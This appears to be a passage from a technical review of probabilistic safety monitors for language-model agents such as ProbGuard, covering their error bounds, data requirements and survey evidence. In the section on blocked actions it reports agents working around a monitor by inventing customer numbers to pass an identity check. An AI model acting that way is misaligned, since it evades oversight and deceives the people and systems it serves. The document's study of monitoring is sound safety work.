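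Small errors also grow over a long run. Suppose a car has a 0.002 probability of a violation at each step and the model estimates 0.001. After 500 steps, which is 50 seconds at Apollo's ten steps per second, the true probability of a violation is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, while the model gives 0.39. Wang and Wei calculate the factor by which an error in the transition probabilities can be magnified in the final result. For the household chains, the factor is between 1 and 481. At 481, an error of 0.0002 in the transitions could shift the result by almost 0.1. For the driving chains, the factor is between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same symbolic state in more than 99.9 per cent of steps.

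### What the sample-size guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a mathematical guarantee about the number of traces. Let p be the true probability that the agent stays safe and p̂ the probability in the learned chain. With enough traces,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Wang and Wei choose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. For the household tasks this takes between 530 and 100,000 traces. For driving, the magnification factor makes the full guarantee impractical. They therefore drop the added counts there and settle for a guarantee about the single property being checked, which takes 185 to 1,016 traces. (Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 runs for simply counting violations to within 0.1.)

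The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to any of the published results. Wang and Wei acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

Even with enough traces, the guarantee allows an error of 0.1, which can be too large to show whether the monitor was right to intervene. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, on either side of the threshold.

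The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. Wang and Wei state that the guarantee does not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction, so recording more traces would not correct the merged errands in the stove example. It also does not cover a wrong definition of "unsafe", or conditions different from those in which the traces were recorded.

Those conditions change whenever a developer replaces the language model, rewrites the prompt or adds a tool. ProbGuard's own warnings also change them, because the agent then acts on a prompt that appeared in none of the training traces. The probabilities computed after a warning are therefore based on the behaviour of agents that had not been warned.

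AgentGuard's continuous updates help, but only slowly if old and new counts have the same weight. Suppose a tool failed in 10 of 1,000 recorded uses, and a new language model makes it fail 10 per cent of the time. After 100 more uses, the estimate is about 20/1,100, or 1.8 per cent, less than a fifth of the true rate. Starting a new count with every change of model or prompt avoids this but discards most of the data.

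### The wider evidence on checking language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. The studies came from a search of six databases in May 2026. The survey rates the certainty of nine main claims using GRADE, a scale from medical research. Two claims were rated "moderate", seven "very low" and none "high". "Very low" means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

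ProbGuard's early warnings in driving are among the seven. The grade reflects the narrow range of tests and the lack of independent replication, not evidence that the method fails. The survey also misreports ProbGuard's completion rate in household tasks as 80.4 per cent. With the monitor, the agent completed 47.74 per cent of tasks, which is 80.4 per cent of its rate without one.

#### Translating requirements

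A learned model is of little use if the formula does not express the intended requirement. Many developers want a language model to write the formula, and the survey describes this as the main bottleneck. On a benchmark for PDDL, a language for planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid code in 96.1 per cent of cases, but the code had the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent.

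These figures are a poor guide to how well current models write PCTL, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a PDDL problem is usually much longer than a safety formula. For LTL, a different test cited in the survey found accuracy of 44.4 per cent without help and 86.11 per cent when a user could clarify the requirement. Valid syntax is still no evidence that a formula has the correct meaning, and a model checker will compute a precise probability for the wrong formula without reporting an error.

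#### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

In a study of two small open models on simulated customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The study's term for this loss is the "verifier tax". When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often tried others, for example by inventing customer numbers to get past an identity check.

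Dantas and colleagues suggest that probabilistic monitoring avoids the problem because it issues warnings and leaves people to intervene, instead of trying to block every violation. ProbGuard's household experiment did not test this, because its warnings went to the agent itself. Re-prompting the agent in that experiment still reduced the number of completed tasks, though by much less than halting it did. Agent-C, another system in the survey, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one, and its tests showed no such loss. With Agent-C, GPT-5 followed all the rules and completed 70.6 per cent of tasks, up from 66.1 per cent. The effect of enforcement on task completion therefore depends heavily on whether the agent has a safe way to continue.

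#### Whether anyone has applied PRISM to agent plans

In an appendix, Dantas and colleagues write that no study in their sample applies "PRISM-style PCTL model checking" to the plans of language-model agents. Read broadly, this claim conflicts with two studies in the sample. ProbGuard uses PRISM to answer PCTL queries about an agent's behaviour, and VeriPlan, according to Koohestani, uses PRISM to check plans written by a language model against a user's constraints.

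The sentence can be right only in the narrow sense that no study in the sample computes the probability that a particular plan satisfies a PCTL formula. ProbGuard checks a chain learned from past behaviour, whereas a plan is a list of actions the agent intends to carry out. VeriPlan does check plans, but the survey classes it as ordinary model checking with temporal logic, so its constraints may not involve probabilities.

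The survey's sample is incomplete, so the sentence does not describe the field as a whole. When three of the survey's authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant records missing from the sample, including AgentGuard. They left the sample unchanged but mention AgentGuard in the text as work outside it that applies probabilistic model checking to agents. The sample also lacks TriCEGAR, which uses Storm, and the studies in which Gross and colleagues used Storm to check language models as policies and as text generators.
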